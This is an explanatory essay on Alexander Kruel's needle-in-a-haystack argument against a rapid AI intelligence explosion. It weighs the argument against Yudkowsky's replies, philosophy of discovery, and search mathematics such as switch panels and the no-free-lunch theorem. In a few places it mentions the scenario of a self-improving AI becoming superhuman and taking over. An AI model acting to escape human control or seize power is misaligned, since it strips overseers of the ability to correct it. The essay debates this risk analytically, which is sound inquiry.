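# The needle-in-a-haystack argument: can unforeseen technologies be found by searching for them?

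## The argument and the claim about AI that it answers

According to the needle-in-a-haystack argument, nobody can aim a search at a discovery that nobody has yet conceived of, because nothing indicates where to look. A searcher can only look in many places and hope to be lucky.

Alexander Kruel, a blogger with the username XiXiDu, put the argument in this form in late 2011, in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. He was discussing whether an AI could quickly find much better algorithms for itself. Kruel wrote that people who expect this assume enough computing power would let an AI pull improved algorithms out of "solution space" as if they were signposted. "But unknown unknowns are not signposted," he objected, and he compared the search to finding a needle in a haystack. Kruel was not an AI researcher, but he was interviewing people who were. The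 page *Interview series on risks from AI* lists the many scientists he began to question that year. One of his questions was how likely an AI of roughly human ability was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years.

The forecast he was answering came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, a sceptical economist, debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts, which the institute published as a book in 2013. Near the end, Yudkowsky predicted that at some point there would be "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, where others thought of years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. The forecast became known as "foom".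 A later critique, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, describes foom as a rise from the capability of one human to that of human civilisation in days or hours, and says that versions of the idea still help drive arguments about AI risk. The more general term is *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI systems.

Kruel accepted that humans could build superhuman AI, but he doubted that it could then advance rapidly by searching for improvements to itself.

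### Kinds of ignorance and kinds of search

Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002, and Kruel opened one of his posts with the quotation. The philosopher Ann Kerwin had worked out a similar scheme in 1993. Smithson's *How can we know unknown unknowns?* describes her scheme as a grid of four: things can be known or unknown, and a person can be aware or unaware of which they are. A *known unknown* is a question that someone has posed but not yet answered, such as the shortest route through fifty given cities. An *unknown unknown* is something a searcher does not know and has not thought of. The label depends on the searcher, since one person's unknown unknown may be well known to someone else. One of Kruel's critics used this point to argue that an AI would probably start with much of human knowledge.

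Prospecting for gold illustrates the terms used to describe search. The *search space* is the set of all candidates a search could examine, here every plot of land in the territory. A *signpost* is any information about which untested candidates are more likely to succeed, such as flakes of gold in a stream. *Targeted search* picks the next candidate by its expected contribution to a stated goal, as when a prospector follows the flakes upstream. *Broad exploration* spreads effort over many different candidates without requiring each to serve the goal, as when a survey team samples every kind of terrain and records whatever it finds. *Blind search* uses no information about where success is more likely, as when a prospector digs at random spots.

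An *evaluator* scores a candidate after somebody has proposed it, much as an assay tests a lump of rock. A *stepping stone* is an intermediate find that makes a later one reachable, whether or not the two look alike. For example, the road to a copper mine may open up a valley with gold in it. In a *deceptive problem*, getting closer to the goal by the chosen measure leads away from the path that reaches it. River gold settles where the current slows, so a prospector who always moves to the richest gravel can end up at a bend in the river, miles from the vein.

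Kruel's argument concerns *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvement in AI that comes from better methods rather than more computing power or data. Here the search space consists of possible programs. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and useful programs are much longer. No searcher can try them all, so success depends heavily on whether there are signposts.

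### The argument step by step

Kruel never laid the argument out formally. His comments and a post of mid-November 2011, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, supply these steps:

1. A large, sudden jump in AI capability takes new algorithms. Faster hardware and a growing pile of specialised programs will not produce it.
2. The algorithms that matter most are unknown unknowns, to the AI as much as to its makers.
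3. No signposts lead to unknown unknowns.
4. Without signposts targeted search fails, and a searcher depends on luck over many trials.
5. More intelligence does not extend the searcher's reach fast enough to make up for the growing distance between one discovery and the next.
6. The trials cost time and resources, and intelligence alone cannot remove that cost.

Conclusion: an AI is unlikely to find much better algorithms for itself within hours or weeks.

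Kruel relied on thought experiments to support premise 1. He suggested that a chimpanzee whose brain ran a million times faster would not soon reach human intelligence, and that a sped-up Babylonian mathematician would not come up with quantum physics in a short time, or with place-value notation in a few days. (The last example is poorly chosen, because Babylonian scribes already used a base-60 place-value system.) These thought experiments appeal to intuition. The Babylonian one also supports premise 6 at least as much as premise 1, because much of what the mathematician lacks is instruments, colleagues and experimental results.

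Premise 4 rests on a comparison with evolution. Kruel granted that intelligence has advantages over natural selection. It pursues goals, thinks ahead, experiments directly and copies existing solutions. It can also jump "fitness gaps", crossing a stretch of worse designs to reach a better one, which natural selection cannot do because every step has to be useful in itself. But he claimed that both rely on "dumb luck" to find anything genuinely new. He even saw an advantage in evolution's blindness, which lets it find things where no rational agent would think to look, and he wondered whether the noisiness of the human brain helps people similarly, by distracting them from the path that the evidence recommends.

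One of his examples was that aircraft still fall short of birds and insects in energy efficiency and manoeuvrability. Commenters objected that size spoils the comparison. Doubling an animal's length makes its muscles about four times as strong but its weight eight times as great, so small fliers have an advantage that doesn't come from better design. Another commenter pointed out that cars, trains and boats travel faster than animals and keep going for longer. A further difficulty is that the example compares finished designs, which are little guide to how much luck went into finding them.

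Premise 5 comes from the November post, in which Kruel described intelligence as "an effective searchlight for unknown unknowns". Each gain in intelligence makes the light reach further, but each discovery may leave the next one further away, and an intelligence explosion requires the reach to grow faster than the distance. If every improvement doubles the reach but the next discovery is three times as far away as the last, each step takes longer than the one before and the process peters out. If the reach triples and the distance only doubles, the process accelerates. This searchlight condition appears as a formula in models of research productivity.

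Kruel thought the gaps between discoveries would grow faster than the ability to search across them. He wrote elsewhere that conceptual revolutions are scattered at random across design space and become disproportionately rarer with each step of optimisation. He offered no measurements, and the commenters who looked for some disagreed. One cited the fossil record of brain sizes and the rise in IQ scores as signs of growth that had been accelerating for some 500 million years. Another observed that some single universities now have more scientists than there were at any point in the nineteenth century, yet ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations do not appear all the time. Both could be right, because ability can grow quickly while each unit of it yields less discovery. Whether the searchlight condition holds depends on which effect is larger.

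Kruel also argued that an AI would have to estimate what a smarter successor would be worth before spending resources on it. It can build and test a small improvement, but for a leap like the one from chimpanzee to human, he argued, it cannot know where the new design lies, how to recognise the insights that lead there, or how much time and other resources the search will take. A commenter answered that an agent can always assign probabilities, however rough, and that a hundred small improvements in quick succession might amount to the leap anyway. Kruel thought it unclear that small steps ever add up to such a leap. Neither side had evidence to settle this disagreement about stepping stones.

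Kruel wrote that he might very well be wrong about all of this, and that he had "no clue" about machine learning, computer science or mathematics. He did not rule out that someone would very soon stumble on a simple algorithm that improves itself, becomes superhuman and takes over. "If forced", he would give that about 1%, but he was uncomfortable doing so because he thought numerical probabilities misleading where the evidence consists of informal arguments. The figure covers only a sudden takeoff, and he added that AI could be dangerous without one. It also reflects more than the haystack argument, since he had doubts about hardware, about how much an AI would need human cooperation and about slow feedback from the physical world. In March 2012, in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he set out the wider case as a list of premises that must all be true for a donation to Yudkowsky's institute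 to make sense.

### Three readings of "unknown unknown"

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and whether that premise is true depends on what an unknown unknown is. Kruel uses the phrase for three different situations.

Sometimes the answer is unknown but a test for it exists. Nobody may know the quickest way to multiply two large tables of numbers, yet anyone can check a proposed method and count its steps. The question is a known unknown, and only the winning method is something nobody has thought of. The argument is weakest on this *open-answer* reading, because an evaluator that gives partial credit also guides the search. A method that saves a few steps is a hint about where to find one that saves more. The argument still has some force because even a perfect evaluator may give no such guidance, as with a combination lock that gives no hint until every digit is right. One commenter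 pointed out that circuit design and memory management, both relevant to an AI improving itself, involve problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Even the well-posed parts of self-improvement might then go slowly, though the same commenter acknowledged that the cases that come up in practice may be much easier than the worst ones.

On the *out-of-reach* reading, the answer lies outside what the current search can express or reach. A program that adjusts the numerical settings of a chess engine may find the best settings, but it will never return a new kind of engine, because no combination of settings describes one. Kruel's Babylonian fits this reading, as does his remark that the next level of intelligence lies over an AI's "conceptual horizon". The argument has force against a searcher that cannot change its search space. It has less force against one that can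 enlarge the space, for example by inventing a notation or borrowing a technique from another field. How much less depends on whether stepping stones lead from the old space into the new.

On the *unasked-question* reading, nobody has posed the question, so no evaluator exists either. This reading suits the argument best, since a targeted search needs a target. Even so, premise 3 has exceptions. A contributor to the forum thread *What might it look like to systematize the search strategy that returns blindspots?* describes an app whose daily sign-ups seemed to vary at random. If users decide independently, a daily count of N should vary by roughly the square root of N, so about 100 either way for a count of 10,000. The real variation was far larger, so there had to be a common cause. The team found that the servers sometimes backed up and sign-ups collapsed. Nobody had been asking about the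 servers, but the team could tell from the mismatch between expectation and data that there was something to find before they knew what it was.

People have already asked how to find better algorithms for AI and have benchmarks to score the answers. This suggests that the open-answer reading fits an AI searching for ways to improve itself, and that the argument is weak in this case. Kruel thought that intelligence is mainly good for adapting earlier discoveries and solving well-defined problems, and that the next level of intelligence is "by definition not well-defined". If so, the benchmarks measure small steps and have no bearing on progress to the next level. A commenter asked whether general relativity had been a well-defined problem. Kruel thought Einstein had been lucky in his timing, because earlier discoveries had made the time ripe. Here Kruel concedes a good deal, because he accepts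 that earlier discoveries can make a later one easier to reach, and perhaps easier to see.

### The first replies

Several commenters accepted that luck plays a part but denied that it matters much. One wrote that evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, without knowing where to look, and that further improvement could use the same method, only faster. This reply disputes the premises about speed and resources but not premise 3. Kruel had anticipated it in the original comment, where he called a large speed-up of evolution one more assumption about what is technically feasible and what resources are available. The strength of the reply depends on how much time and resources each trial takes. Kruel had asked in his November post why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter could answer that one now had, by playing against itself.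 This is possible in chess because the rules supply the evaluator and a computer can play a game with very little computation. The example is a success on the open-answer reading, but it does not affect the other two readings.

Another commenter recalled reading that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could search all of design space and would not need luck. Design space is too large for this to be literally possible. Someone else in the thread gave a better version, using the example of calculating a remote digit of pi. A patient calculator can do it by brute force, but an intelligent one looks for a shortcut. On this view, "dumb luck" is a label for a process that Kruel had not looked into. Yudkowsky addressed the subject in 2013, in a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* titled "Returns on Unknown Unknowns".

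Another commenter argued that more innovation happens where there are more scientists, where they have higher IQs and where they have more time to think, and that AI could multiply all of these. The effect of having more scientists is little evidence that research depends on more than luck, since blind search also finds more when more people take part. The effect of ability is stronger evidence, because if only luck mattered, cleverer searchers would do no better than others with the same number of tries.

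Another reply argued that each generation of intelligence could build a better one. Natural selection produced intelligence, and if human minds are better at producing it than natural selection was, they can build something superhuman. That system would probably be better than humans at producing intelligence, and the process would repeat. The commenter acknowledged that the argument doesn't establish how long a generation takes, which might be centuries or minutes. Yudkowsky's forecast was about weeks and hours, so it could be wrong even if the argument is sound.

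The last of the early commenters was uneasy about crediting technology to intelligence. This commenter doubted that technology would advance twice as fast if everyone could think twice as fast, because the slow part is building and testing things. That supports Kruel's conclusion without appealing to unknown unknowns, since a searcher with excellent clues about where to look would still have to wait for results. The point applies most clearly to aircraft and drugs. When an AI looks for better algorithms, its experiments are computations, so the wait depends on how much computing power each test needs and how much the AI can get.

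## Philosophical arguments about looking for what one cannot describe

Kruel's third premise, that no signposts lead to unknown unknowns, resembles a much older argument in Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Socrates and Meno are trying to define virtue, and neither can. Meno asks how anyone can search for a thing without knowing what it is, and how a searcher who happened to find it would recognise it. Plato answered that the soul learned everything in an earlier existence, so discovery is recollection. Few philosophers accept this answer today, but philosophers still discuss Meno's question.

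### Recognising an answer

In the 1960s Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, restated the question as a dilemma. People who know what they are looking for have no problem to solve, and people who don't know cannot expect to find anything. Polanyi's answer was that scientists have "tacit knowledge", which they cannot put into words.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a simpler answer. *Discussion* (Simon, 1977) describes how people can know what they are looking for and still have a problem. He held that stating a problem takes a test for solutions and a generator, a procedure that produces candidates. Someone who wants the two prime factors of a 600-digit number knows what would count as success, because multiplying two candidates together checks them instantly, but may still have no hope of finding them. Anyone who knows the rules of chess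 can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that simply produces winning moves.

This answers Meno on the open-answer reading, where a test exists and only the answer is missing. We can recognize the answer if we find it, though finding it may still be difficult. The other two readings remain unanswered. On the out-of-reach reading, even a perfect test doesn't help if the generator can never produce the winning candidate. On the unasked-question reading, nobody has specified a test.

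Gary Cziko argues in *The Origin and Growth of Human Knowledge* that the remaining difficulty lies in new concepts. If virtue were one-third goodness, one-third fairness and one-third moral strength, a teacher could explain it to anyone who understood those three. Most concepts do not break down so neatly into old ones, and for them Meno's question remains just as hard to answer.

Still, the same test can apply to many questions. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, points out that a searcher doesn't have to produce new knowledge knowingly, as long as there are criteria for judging what turns up. Such criteria can be very general. The team with the erratic app sign-ups, for example, needed only a habit of comparing data with what they expected. General criteria let a searcher recognise some answers to questions nobody has asked, but they give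 little help in deciding where to look first.

### Popper on predicting knowledge

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued about prediction rather than search. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the idea that history follows laws from which social scientists can foretell its course. His argument runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
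2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. The reason for that step is that if knowledge grows, people will learn things tomorrow that they do not know today, and anyone who could state those things today would already know them. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts the invention of the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so invents it.

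Popper added that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. A machine that tries has to work the results out, so it gets them no sooner than it would have anyway. A faster machine might work them out first, but that machine would then have the knowledge, and Popper meant the claim to cover whole societies of predictors taken together.

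Nobody can predict the full content of a discovery without making it, but people can sometimes predict part of it. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in the periodic table and correctly described elements that chemists had yet to find. A defender of Popper can reply that the real discovery was the periodic pattern, which nobody had predicted, and that the new elements followed from it. That seems right, but it also means that one unforeseen discovery can provide detailed guidance to the next several.

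Forecasts of timing are often poor. Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on the morning of 19 September 1994, when the missing idea came to him. Nobody was better placed to judge how near the proof was. But one bad estimate does not make all such estimates worthless. If they were all worthless, we would have no reason, at even odds, to bet against a commercial fusion plant opening next month rather than for it.

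Popper's argument is also compatible with raising the rate of discovery. A landowner who sends out ten prospectors instead of one can expect more gold sooner, without knowing where they will find it. The contradiction arises only when someone claims to know what a discovery will contain. Yudkowsky's forecast was mostly about how quickly an AI would gain capability, so the logical part of Popper's argument doesn't apply to it, though the forecast may have other faults.

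Popper gives some support to Kruel's point that an AI can only estimate how valuable a smarter successor would be. But Kruel's searchlight argument, in which the gaps between discoveries outgrow the ability to cross them, is itself a prediction about unknown discoveries, so it also fails if nobody can predict anything about future discoveries.

### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell tried to explain how people find things they could not have predicted. He proposed that new knowledge comes from *blind variation and selective retention*. A thinker produces trial ideas, tests them against the world or a mental picture of it, and keeps the ones that pass. By "blind" Campbell meant, among other things, that the trials are "uncorrelated with the solution", so that a correct one is no more likely to come up at one point in the series than at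 another. Blind trials need not be random. Someone who searches a field for a lost ring strip by strip follows a strict order, but the order has nothing to do with where the ring is.

Campbell's reasoning resembles Kruel's. A person who goes beyond existing knowledge has no knowledge left to guide them, so the last step must be blind. Campbell thought this applied to "all genuine increases in knowledge" (quoted in Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory*). Cziko also raises the worry that the theory is true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried. If a step counts as new only when nothing guided it, no discovery could ever be evidence against the theory. Cziko thinks the theory can be put in a more testable form.

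Simon and others objected that problem-solvers do not search blindly. They use *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually help but can fail. Logic Theorist, a program that Simon helped to write in the 1950s, proved theorems by transforming one logical formula into another. One of its heuristics was to keep any transformation that made the formula more similar to the desired result and discard any that made it less similar. This greatly reduced the search, but the program missed roundabout proofs, in which the formula has to become less similar to the result before it becomes more similar. Theorems that need such proofs are deceptive problems for that heuristic.

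Campbell replied that a good heuristic represents "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort" and so cannot explain what is new in a solution. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post, quotes this reply as part of a running disagreement between two of Campbell's readers. One thinks Campbell means that any heuristic that might fail is itself blind. The other, who wrote the post, thinks he means that only the search within the space narrowed by the heuristic is blind. The second interpretation fits the text better, because Campbell goes on to contrast applying what is already known with blindly generating alternatives.

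On that interpretation Campbell and Simon can both be right, and the practical question is how much of the narrowing comes from heuristics and how much from blind trial. For example, a searcher who starts with about a million candidates must halve the field twenty times to reach a single one. If heuristics narrow the field to four, they account for eighteen of those halvings and blind trial for the other two. Campbell could still call the final choice blind, but it would be odd to conclude that the searcher had relied on luck.

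Campbell could also argue that earlier blind trials produced the heuristics. This may be true of the whole history of knowledge since the first living cells. But Kruel's argument is about how long an AI would need from its starting point, and a good inherited heuristic saves the AI the same amount of time however it was first found.

Another critic, Gabora (2013), rejects the idea of a pool of rival candidates. She argues that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the criteria by which he judged the next, so the sketches never competed in a single round of selection. If so, a search can begin without a settled evaluator and develop one along the way. That would make the problem slightly less severe on the unasked-question reading, at least in art, where the artist decides what counts as success.

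### Blindness as a matter of degree

Dean Simonton, the psychologist who has defended Campbell's theory most persistently, used to call it Darwinian and to equate "blind" with "random". He later concluded that both were departures from Campbell, who had not even cited Darwin. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

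- *p* is the initial probability that the idea comes to mind.
- *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be.
- *v* is how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand.

An idea is blind to the extent that *v* is low. Its creativity, *c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), is the product of its originality, usefulness and surprise, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. Its "sightedness", or how far existing expertise guided it, is *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*.

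| Idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Creativity *c* | Sightedness *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the quadratic formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An even mix of guidance and surprise | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An unusual idea backed by a hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A valuable find made by pure accident | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second row matters most for the haystack argument because it covers ideas that are partly guided and partly blind. Simonton suspects that much creativity is of this modest kind. Under Premise 3, signposts are either present or absent, but on this account a searcher can have partial guidance.

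Simonton also distinguishes *elimination*, where the searcher knows that one of the candidates will work, from *exploration*, where perhaps none will. When James Watson was fitting together the four bases of DNA, he knew that one of four possible arrangements had to be right, so each had a one-in-four chance. Working through *k* equally likely candidates takes (*k* + 1)/2 attempts on average, which is 2.5 for four candidates and about 500 for a thousand. A palaeontologist digging for hominid fossils at an untried site has no guarantee that there are any. Kruel's AI has no guarantee either when it looks for an algorithm far better than any in existence, although the human brain shows that there is something to find up to the level of human ability.

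Simonton's main result is that highly creative ideas must be largely blind. This follows because his formula for creativity includes the factor (1 − *v*), which measures blindness. He acknowledges that this can make the theory look like a tautology, but maintains that it yields testable predictions. The result also concerns the wrong quantity for Kruel's argument. An AI searching for better algorithms needs a high *u*, whether or not the idea is surprising. An algorithm with *p* = 0.9, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.9 has a creativity of only 0.01, yet it runs just as fast as one that somebody found by accident. Kruel's argument also requires that the algorithms behind a large jump all have a low *v*, which neither Campbell nor Simonton establishes.

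### Yudkowsky's case for intelligent search

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats unknown unknowns as a reason to expect more from an intelligent agent. People in the nineteenth century did not foresee molecular nanotechnology, and much of today's technology would have looked like magic to people in the eleventh. There may be possibilities that nobody now imagines, perhaps including some that current physics seems to forbid. Some will be bad, but an agent can choose not to use those. Yudkowsky writes that unknown unknowns add variance, and that rational agents "will select on that variance in a positive direction".

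Suppose, for illustration, that each unknown opportunity is equally likely to bring a gain or a loss of ten units. An agent that had to accept them all would average zero. An agent that could examine each one first and take only the good ones would average five units per opportunity examined. But if each examination uses up six units, the agent loses one unit per opportunity on average. Selection is therefore worthwhile only if finding and testing opportunities uses up less than it gains, and Kruel disputes that it does. Yudkowsky has shown why unknown unknowns are worth more to a better selector, but not that the selector can find them quickly.

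He recognises that there are limits on what can be found, and that new physics can reveal more of them, as the discovery of a maximum speed did. If faster-than-light travel were possible, the absence of visitors from other civilisations would be harder to explain, so there is probably no loophole that allows it.

Yudkowsky's evidence about what a search can find comes from evolution, and he draws nearly the opposite lesson from it to Kruel's. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, so a search need not be more sophisticated than natural selection to succeed. But it took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ trials, counting each organism as one, by the estimate Yudkowsky cites. He adds that the true figure could be far higher, because people can only observe a planet where the search succeeded.

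Human engineers have beaten natural selection in many particular capacities with far fewer trials. Yudkowsky's examples are the wheel against the cheetah, the skyscraper against the redwood and the Saturn V rocket against the falcon. If eight billion people each tested one design every second for a century, they would test about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ designs, some forty billion times fewer than the lower estimate for evolution. So engineers cannot have succeeded by blind search on anything like evolution's scale. Yudkowsky suggests that they use regularities in the search space or, in this report's terms, that they read signposts.

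One weakness of the comparison is that a cheetah, unlike a car, has to grow from a single cell, feed itself and reproduce. Engineers had an easier problem and also searched more cleverly, and the examples do not show how much each contributed. The examples are still strong evidence against the idea that intelligence has little advantage in finding new designs. The wheel is also relevant to the out-of-reach reading, since people found it in a region of design space that animal evolution had hardly entered.

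Yudkowsky argues from these two cases that an AI could fall between them. It might have less insight than a human computer scientist but try many more improvements, and it might examine fewer designs than natural selection but choose them better. It would also have the advantage that it could use each improvement to look for the next one, whereas evolution did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations.

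Researchers keep building systems that combine search and insight in new ways, and by 2013 none had set off an intelligence explosion. To estimate the chance that a future system will, Yudkowsky applied Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success if all *n* previous trials failed. After twenty failures, the next attempt has about a 5% chance of success, but there is about a 49% chance that at least one of the next twenty succeeds. He can therefore think that the next system is unlikely to set off an explosion, but that some system in the coming decades is much more likely to. This reasoning is weaker than it looks because the rule is built on the assumption that success is possible. However many attempts have failed, it gives a high chance of an explosion over enough further attempts.

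Yudkowsky also describes how he could be wrong. Mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice, and a program that optimises other programs does not become superhuman when run repeatedly on itself. Perhaps no practical amount of half-intelligent search would be enough, and people must keep improving an AI until it can do computer science itself. He guessed, mostly from ignorance, that the threshold lies somewhere in the very wide range between an improved program optimiser and a fast, massively parallel copy of the mathematician John von Neumann.

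He questioned the appeal to unknown possibilities itself. Nobody can refute the suggestion that a superintelligence will think of something its critics have not. He called such an argument "insensitive to reality" because people could make it just as well in a world where it was false. He was not sure how to arrange a debate so that, if there were no large unknown returns, the participants would find this out. He therefore insisted that his case for an intelligence explosion was meant to stand without them.

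The haystack argument can go wrong in the same way. If Kruel's supporters say that any discovery an AI makes quickly must have been signposted, no result can count against them. Kruel avoided this by drawing a conclusion about timescales of hours and weeks, which measurements of AI progress can support or undermine.

### Whether given concepts can yield new ones

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that an AI's search can take it beyond the ideas its makers started with. Several philosophers of science question how far current machine learning can do this. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can draw any inference from data. Ratti (2020), in *What Kind of Novelties Can Machine Learning Possibly Generate?*, distinguishes three grades of novelty in molecular biology. The weakest is a new model that extends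 existing theory, the next is a revision to a family of models, and the strongest is a change in the concepts biologists use to describe what they study.

Ratti concludes that machine learning achieves only the weakest grade. Biologists use existing concepts to label the examples from which a system learns, or to interpret the groups it finds in unlabelled data. When a system produces an unexpected result, they use existing theory to decide whether to trust it. Ratti still sees a benefit, because a machine can be more systematic than people in exploring the hypotheses that a theory allows. Such a machine searches a given space thoroughly without enlarging it, as on the out-of-reach reading.

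In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion answers Ratti and another philosopher, Florian Boge, by reconstructing what their arguments have in common. In Champion's reconstruction, both assume that strong novelty means a change in how people conceptualise phenomena, and that a model designed with existing concepts does not bring about significant change of that kind. These premises imply that building existing concepts into a system limits the novelty it can produce.

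Champion rejects the second premise because a label can identify something without explaining it. Seismologists trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. The labels recorded only whether a place had an aftershock, so nobody had to understand aftershocks to write them. The network did much better than existing theory, and its success led researchers to physical quantities missing from that theory. The Go program AlphaGo is a similar case, since its designers gave it the ordinary concept of winning. Hall and Vold, in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns*, credit it with strategies that people did not know they were missing.

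Champion considers the first premise too narrow because there are other kinds of strong novelty, including the elimination of *deep ignorance*. A person is deeply ignorant of a truth when it has never occurred to them, so they neither believe it, disbelieve it, nor suspend judgement about it. This is nearly the definition of an unknown unknown. Champion's example is a study in which a network learned to predict, partly from photographs, which defendants judges would detain before trial. The researchers altered synthetic faces to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention and asked people without specialist knowledge to describe the difference. The participants named two features that earlier research had not considered: how well-groomed and how heavy-faced a defendant looked.

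This is good evidence that a search with a conventional target can find a factor nobody had thought of. However, people chose the question and put the pattern into words. Champion deliberately counts what humans and machines learn together, whereas an AI improving itself without human help would have to do both. Boge thinks deep learning can prompt radical changes of concept, but that where there is little theory, seeing what a network has found requires people with sufficiently "exotic" ideas. Champion finds it plausible that networks form something like concepts of their own, but is less sure that these would give science a stronger kind of novelty, because people still have to interpret them. The need for interpretation is a smaller obstacle in the search for better algorithms, because a method that scores higher on a sound test is an improvement even if nobody can identify the idea behind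 it.

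## Mathematical results on searching with and without clues

Philosophers disagree about how much guidance a discoverer can have, but mathematicians can calculate how much a given amount of guidance helps, at least for problems simple enough to analyse completely.

### A hundred switches

A panel of 100 switches, each either up or down, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If only one setting is correct, the time it takes to find it depends on what the panel shows after each try.

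The hardest version has a single lamp that lights only when all 100 switches are right. The lamp stays dark whether one switch is wrong or fifty. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ settings a second would need about 20,000 years on average to light it.

No machine can find the right setting in fewer tries, on average, than one that tries settings in random order without repeats. Computer scientists call this problem Needle, and Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, reports that the best possible average is (*N* + 1)/2 tries, where *N* is the number of settings. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that hill-climbing and evolutionary algorithms therefore need a search time that grows exponentially with the number of switches.

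Suppose instead that the panel has ten lamps, and each lights when its own group of ten switches is set correctly. Ten switches have only 1,024 settings, so a searcher who works on one group at a time needs at most 10,240 tries. Working on all ten groups at once cuts this to 1,024, because each try then tests one setting in every group.

A dial that shows how many switches are right makes the problem easier still. The searcher can flip the switches one at a time, leaving each one flipped if the reading rises and flipping it back if the reading falls. This takes about 100 tries, but it doesn't use all the information the dial can provide. A reading between 0 and 100 carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, and specifying the correct setting takes 100 bits, so at least about 15 readings are needed. For large panels, Doerr describes methods that come within about a factor of two of this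 minimum. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that random settings do nearly as well if the searcher works out the answer from the readings afterwards.

With a separate lamp for every switch, two tries are enough, because the first one shows which switches to change.

| What the panel shows | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| One lamp for all 100 switches | about 6 × 10²⁹ on average |
| One lamp for each group of ten | about 10,000 at most, one group at a time |
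| A dial with the number of correct switches | about 100 |
| One lamp for each switch | 2 |

All four panels have the same number of settings, so the difficulty of the search depends much more on the clues than on that number. The huge number of possible computer programs is therefore a weak argument by itself against searching through them. A dial can also lead the search away from the right setting, as in a deceptive problem.

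The difficulty depends mostly on how many switches a searcher has to get right together before anything lights up. With groups of twenty instead of ten, the search takes up to 5 million tries, and with groups of fifty, up to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Every extra switch in a group roughly doubles the work, so a machine that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more switches per group in the same time, although with the dial it could handle a panel a thousand times as large. When there is no partial credit, it is therefore very hard to meet Kruel's searchlight condition, that an AI's reach must grow faster than the distance between discoveries, by speed alone.

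These results count only the tries, not the thinking between them. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group in a network whose members all know each other. In a network of 100 people, a searcher can check each of the 4,950 pairs, work out the answer on paper and confirm it with one more try. Working out the answer may take exponentially long, but a searcher who finds thinking easy and experiments hard would still prefer this method, and an AI might be in that position. With the single lamp, more thinking doesn't help, because each wrong setting rules out only itself.

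The results also assume that the searcher can learn about the panel only by trying settings. Someone who took off the back and followed the wires might find the correct setting without trying any. An AI looking for better algorithms can look behind the panel to some extent, because it can read its own code and the whole scientific literature. But the billions of numbers inside a large neural network are hard for anyone to interpret.

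### The no-free-lunch theorem

It would be convenient to have one search method that did well on every kind of problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that there isn't one. They define a problem *f* as an assignment of a score to every candidate in a finite search space. A method *a* tests *m* different candidates, choosing each in the light of earlier scores, and ends up with a list of scores *d*. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂,

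Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where the sum runs over all possible problems. So if every problem counts equally, all methods have the same chance of producing any given list of scores.

For example, if each of three plots of land may or may not contain gold, there are eight possible maps. A prospector who finds gold in the first plot can rule out four of them. Of the four that remain, two have gold in the second plot and two have gold in the third. The counts are the same if the first plot has no gold. Nothing the prospector finds helps in choosing where to dig next, so no policy for choosing can beat another.

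On average over all problems, a method that always moves towards higher scores therefore finds the highest score no sooner than a method that always moves towards lower ones. Any method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the rest.

The theorem depends on giving all problems equal weight, and nearly all of them are random noise. Suppose each of the 1,024 settings of a panel of ten switches has a score of 0 or 1. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign the scores, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ computer programs are shorter than 1,000 bits. So fewer than one problem in sixteen million has enough pattern for a program that short to generate its scores.

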